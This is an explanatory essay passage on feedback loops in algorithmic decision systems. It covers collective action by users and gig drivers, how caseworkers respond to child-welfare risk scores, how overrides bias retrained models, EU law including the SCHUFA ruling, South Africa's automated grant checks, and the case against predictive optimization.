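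Differential privacy is a training method that protects privacy by limiting how much any one person's record can affect a model. In *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), Battiloro and colleagues report that training a model this way can also impede collective action against it. The limit on each person's record reduces the influence people have as a group.

A group's success may harm other people. If fans get a song recommended more often, other songs are recommended less. Baumann finds that when fans coordinate their playlists to promote a song, the service works almost as well as before and other users' recommendations stay largely the same. Each rival artist may therefore lose little, but artists without organised fans can't make up the loss in the same way.

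Collective action can also benefit people outside the group. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) gives conditions under which majority users who care about a minority can improve recommendations without making anyone worse off. Under several assumptions about the platform's objective, the platform benefits too. The result is theoretical and relies on the majority being willing to interact with content for someone else's sake.

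People have less reason to join a group when non-members also benefit. Suppose full success would be worth £100 to a member, joining costs £10, and non-members get 80% of the benefit. Joining gains her only the other 20%, which is worth more than £10 only if the group can already achieve more than half of full success. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues point out that a group that passes this threshold can sustain itself, while a smaller one needs someone to subsidise its members.

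Delivery drivers face this problem. In a campaign called DeclineNow, drivers for the American company DoorDash refused orders that paid too little, because the platform offers a refused order to other drivers at slightly higher pay. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model the campaign in *Decline Now* and find that it always raises the average driver's earnings. However, the drivers who take part benefit only if there are few surplus drivers, because when many are waiting, the better-paid order probably goes to someone else. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer compete at any one time.

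Uber and Lyft drivers have raised fares by turning off their apps together to fake a shortage. This interrupts the pricing loop by giving it false data about supply, and passengers presumably pay the higher fares. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the earlier fares were too low, which can't be judged from the number of drivers who took part.

### Public pressure

People can also pressure the organisation instead of altering its data. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases containing 169 responses to harmful algorithms. They distinguish between responses that protect people within a system, those that pressure whoever runs it, and those that build people's capacity to do either.

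Users can change more through public pressure than by working within a system. Some Booking.com users tried to correct hotel ratings by adjusting their own scores, but the site's formula couldn't produce a rating below 2.5, even for a terrible hotel. Twitter users who suspected that the platform's image-cropping algorithm was racially biased tested it together and published the results, and Twitter changed how it used the algorithm.

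In 2020, an algorithm generated A-level exam grades for British students. After protests, officials withdrew them and used teachers' grades instead. The algorithm had fitted grades to each school's past results. If officials had used it every year, those past results would gradually have become its own earlier output.

DeVrio and colleagues didn't try to measure how often such responses work, and cases that reach the news or a research paper are probably more successful than most. Success can also be temporary. Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after he bought the company. Ride-hailing companies still set pay by algorithm in ways that critics consider discriminatory.

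### What caseworkers do with a score

Many organisations have a person review a model's score before they act on it, and expect that person to catch the model's mistakes. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of discussions in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether to investigate each of 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect.

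The county chose at random which teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score used 460 facts about a family's history to predict how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Teams discussed the report before looking at the score.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but learned little from those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for each score, but the teams discussed only the score. They would have seen from the rates that a middling score doesn't mean even odds. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance.

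When a score agreed with their decision, the teams accepted it without question. When it disagreed, they usually explained why it must be wrong. They thought it lacked context and gave too much weight to old events or to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking. Some explanations were mistaken, since several caseworkers assumed the score used parents' criminal records, which it didn't. But they also had good reason to distrust the score, because it used nothing from the report they were discussing. In one case, it couldn't reflect a child's injury from a fight with her mother.

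The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and overall they found no significant link between scores and decisions. The sample was small, so the true link is uncertain. On the reported figures, the odds of investigation for a family scoring 20 could have been anywhere between one-sixth and three times the odds for a family scoring 1.

The lack of a clear link also suggests that the caseworkers were judging something different from what the model's score measured. If the score had measured the same danger, their judgments would often have matched it even if nobody had looked at it.

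This evidence comes from one county, where the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Staff elsewhere rely on scores more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers on a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a beginner's own judgement may be worse than the score. But as experienced staff leave, an agency may lose the people most able to notice when a score is wrong. People in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they thought their partner was a chatbot, which suggests a similar risk.

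Scores also changed decisions in a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. One possible reason the results differed from those in Douglas County is that the teams there had formed a view before they saw the score.

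### When an override improves the next model

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so a loan officer who approves someone the model would have refused adds to the bank's data, while refusing someone the model would have approved leaves a new gap in it.

Even a useful override can bias the next model. Suppose a bank's model gives 100 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, which is too low for a loan. Half of them have a good reference from a landlord and would repay 90% of the time, and the other half would repay 30% of the time. A loan officer reads the references and approves the first 50, of whom 45 repay. The officer chose well, but the bank's database doesn't include references, so the next model is trained on data showing a 90% repayment rate among people with these features. If it approves all 100 similar applicants the following year, 40 will default.

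The bank could avoid this by recording the reference as a feature. It would then know that people with references are good borrowers, but would still know little about the others. Random approvals would have given it the correct average of 60%. An override therefore helps the next model most when the reviewer has information the model lacks and the organisation records it.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. If a loan officer approves low-scoring applicants only when they remind him of himself, the bank gets no repayment records for other low-scoring applicants. The problem is worse when the model learns directly from the reviewers' decisions, as in the Home Office's visa tool.

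Both decisions that changed in Douglas County went from closing a report to looking into it further. That may have been right for those children. But if reviewers change their decisions only when a score is high, high-scoring families will get more investigations, which create more records. A model that uses past contact with the agency as a feature could then give the same families even higher scores.

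### What European law covers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

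This provision applies to the model, but it leaves out many of the loops described in earlier sections. A bank that trains a new model once a year might argue that each version is fixed and so doesn't "continue to learn". A loop can also run without any learning, for example when a high interest rate causes a default or when rejected people stop applying. Once a loop reaches a stable point, a developer who compares predictions with outcomes may see no bias to correct. Ordinary video and shopping recommendations aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

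Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

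An organisation could try to avoid these limits by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no effective rights against either company, since the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Workday's argument that its customers' recruiters make the decisions raises a similar question in American law.

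The SCHUFA test depends on what people do with a score, so studies like the one in Douglas County could matter in court. Caseworkers there hardly drew on the score, while supervisors in Northampton County drew on it at least for the highest-risk children. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, and the court left German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had affected the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Such an explanation can help someone see what to change before applying again, but it doesn't change the model for people who don't ask for one.

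### The South African grant case

A constitutional challenge can extend to the policy itself. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays 370 rand (about $23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated an automated system's decision as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income.

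The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. The number receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The article attributes this fall to the new process, although the totals alone don't show how many of the people who lost the grant were still entitled to it.

Some people were wrongly refused because the system could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. This could create a feedback loop even though the system followed fixed rules and did not learn. Someone who was refused the grant might borrow from a relative to buy food, and the deposit could then count against her at the next check. Appeals were also online-only, which made it harder for her to explain.

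The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

The High Court's ruling had a broader scope than an override or a better model could, because it concerned the rules for everyone who might apply. But the institute went to court in July 2023, more than a year after the regulations took effect, and the appeal was still pending three years later. People who need money for food can't wait that long, so a lawsuit doesn't replace a quick review by a person who can look at a bank statement.

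### Should some predictions stop?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that we should presume a system illegitimate if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes decisions about that person. This includes COMPAS but not PredPol, which scores places, or the South African checks, which apply fixed rules. They examined eight consequential systems and found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to each. Two of these objections are that a good prediction may not show which action would help, and that people change their behaviour in response to the system.

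Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Most people would reject such a scheme. Wang and colleagues think similar systems in courts and hiring seem more acceptable only because we are used to them. They want developers to have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

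Supporters of prediction reply that the alternatives are poor, since fixed rules are often crude and human judgement is inconsistent and can be biased. Some economists also argue that many decisions need only a good forecast. Their standard example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem like this. They also note that simple formulas, which people can check by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning.

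The Northampton trial is some of the best evidence for keeping a score, because it compared supervisors with and without access to one. Access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that confirmed cases of maltreatment fell by around 1% in counties that adopted such tools, mainly among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. The drop could reflect fewer needless interventions or abuse that investigators missed.

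Neither result rules out a feedback loop. If Northampton's score predicts removal from home, as Douglas County's does, placing more high-scoring children in foster care will make the score look more accurate. A 14-month trial is also too short to show what happens after several rounds of retraining. A county that keeps using its score would therefore need to keep comparing decisions made with and without it, and to judge the score by children's safety instead of by how well it predicts removals.

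Some objections don't depend on trial results. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that predictive scores in court replace knowledge of a defendant's own intentions and choices with facts about people who resemble him. Suppose 99% of the audience at a concert got in without paying. If a court convicted you on that basis, it would convict you even if you had bought a ticket. Geddes thinks the law should treat people as having an open future, but doesn't call for a ban on algorithms in court.

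Judges also made predictions before they had computers, and an American parole tool from 1927 counted the father's nationality or race among its factors. Removing the score wouldn't necessarily remove this way of thinking. But a legislature can forbid particular uses of it, whether a person or a computer does the calculation. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

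The objection is strongest when a score leads to punishment, because people can reasonably expect punishment to depend on what they have done. It is weaker when a score leads to an offer of help. Child protection falls between the two, since the same high score might lead to an offer of counselling for the family or to the removal of a child.
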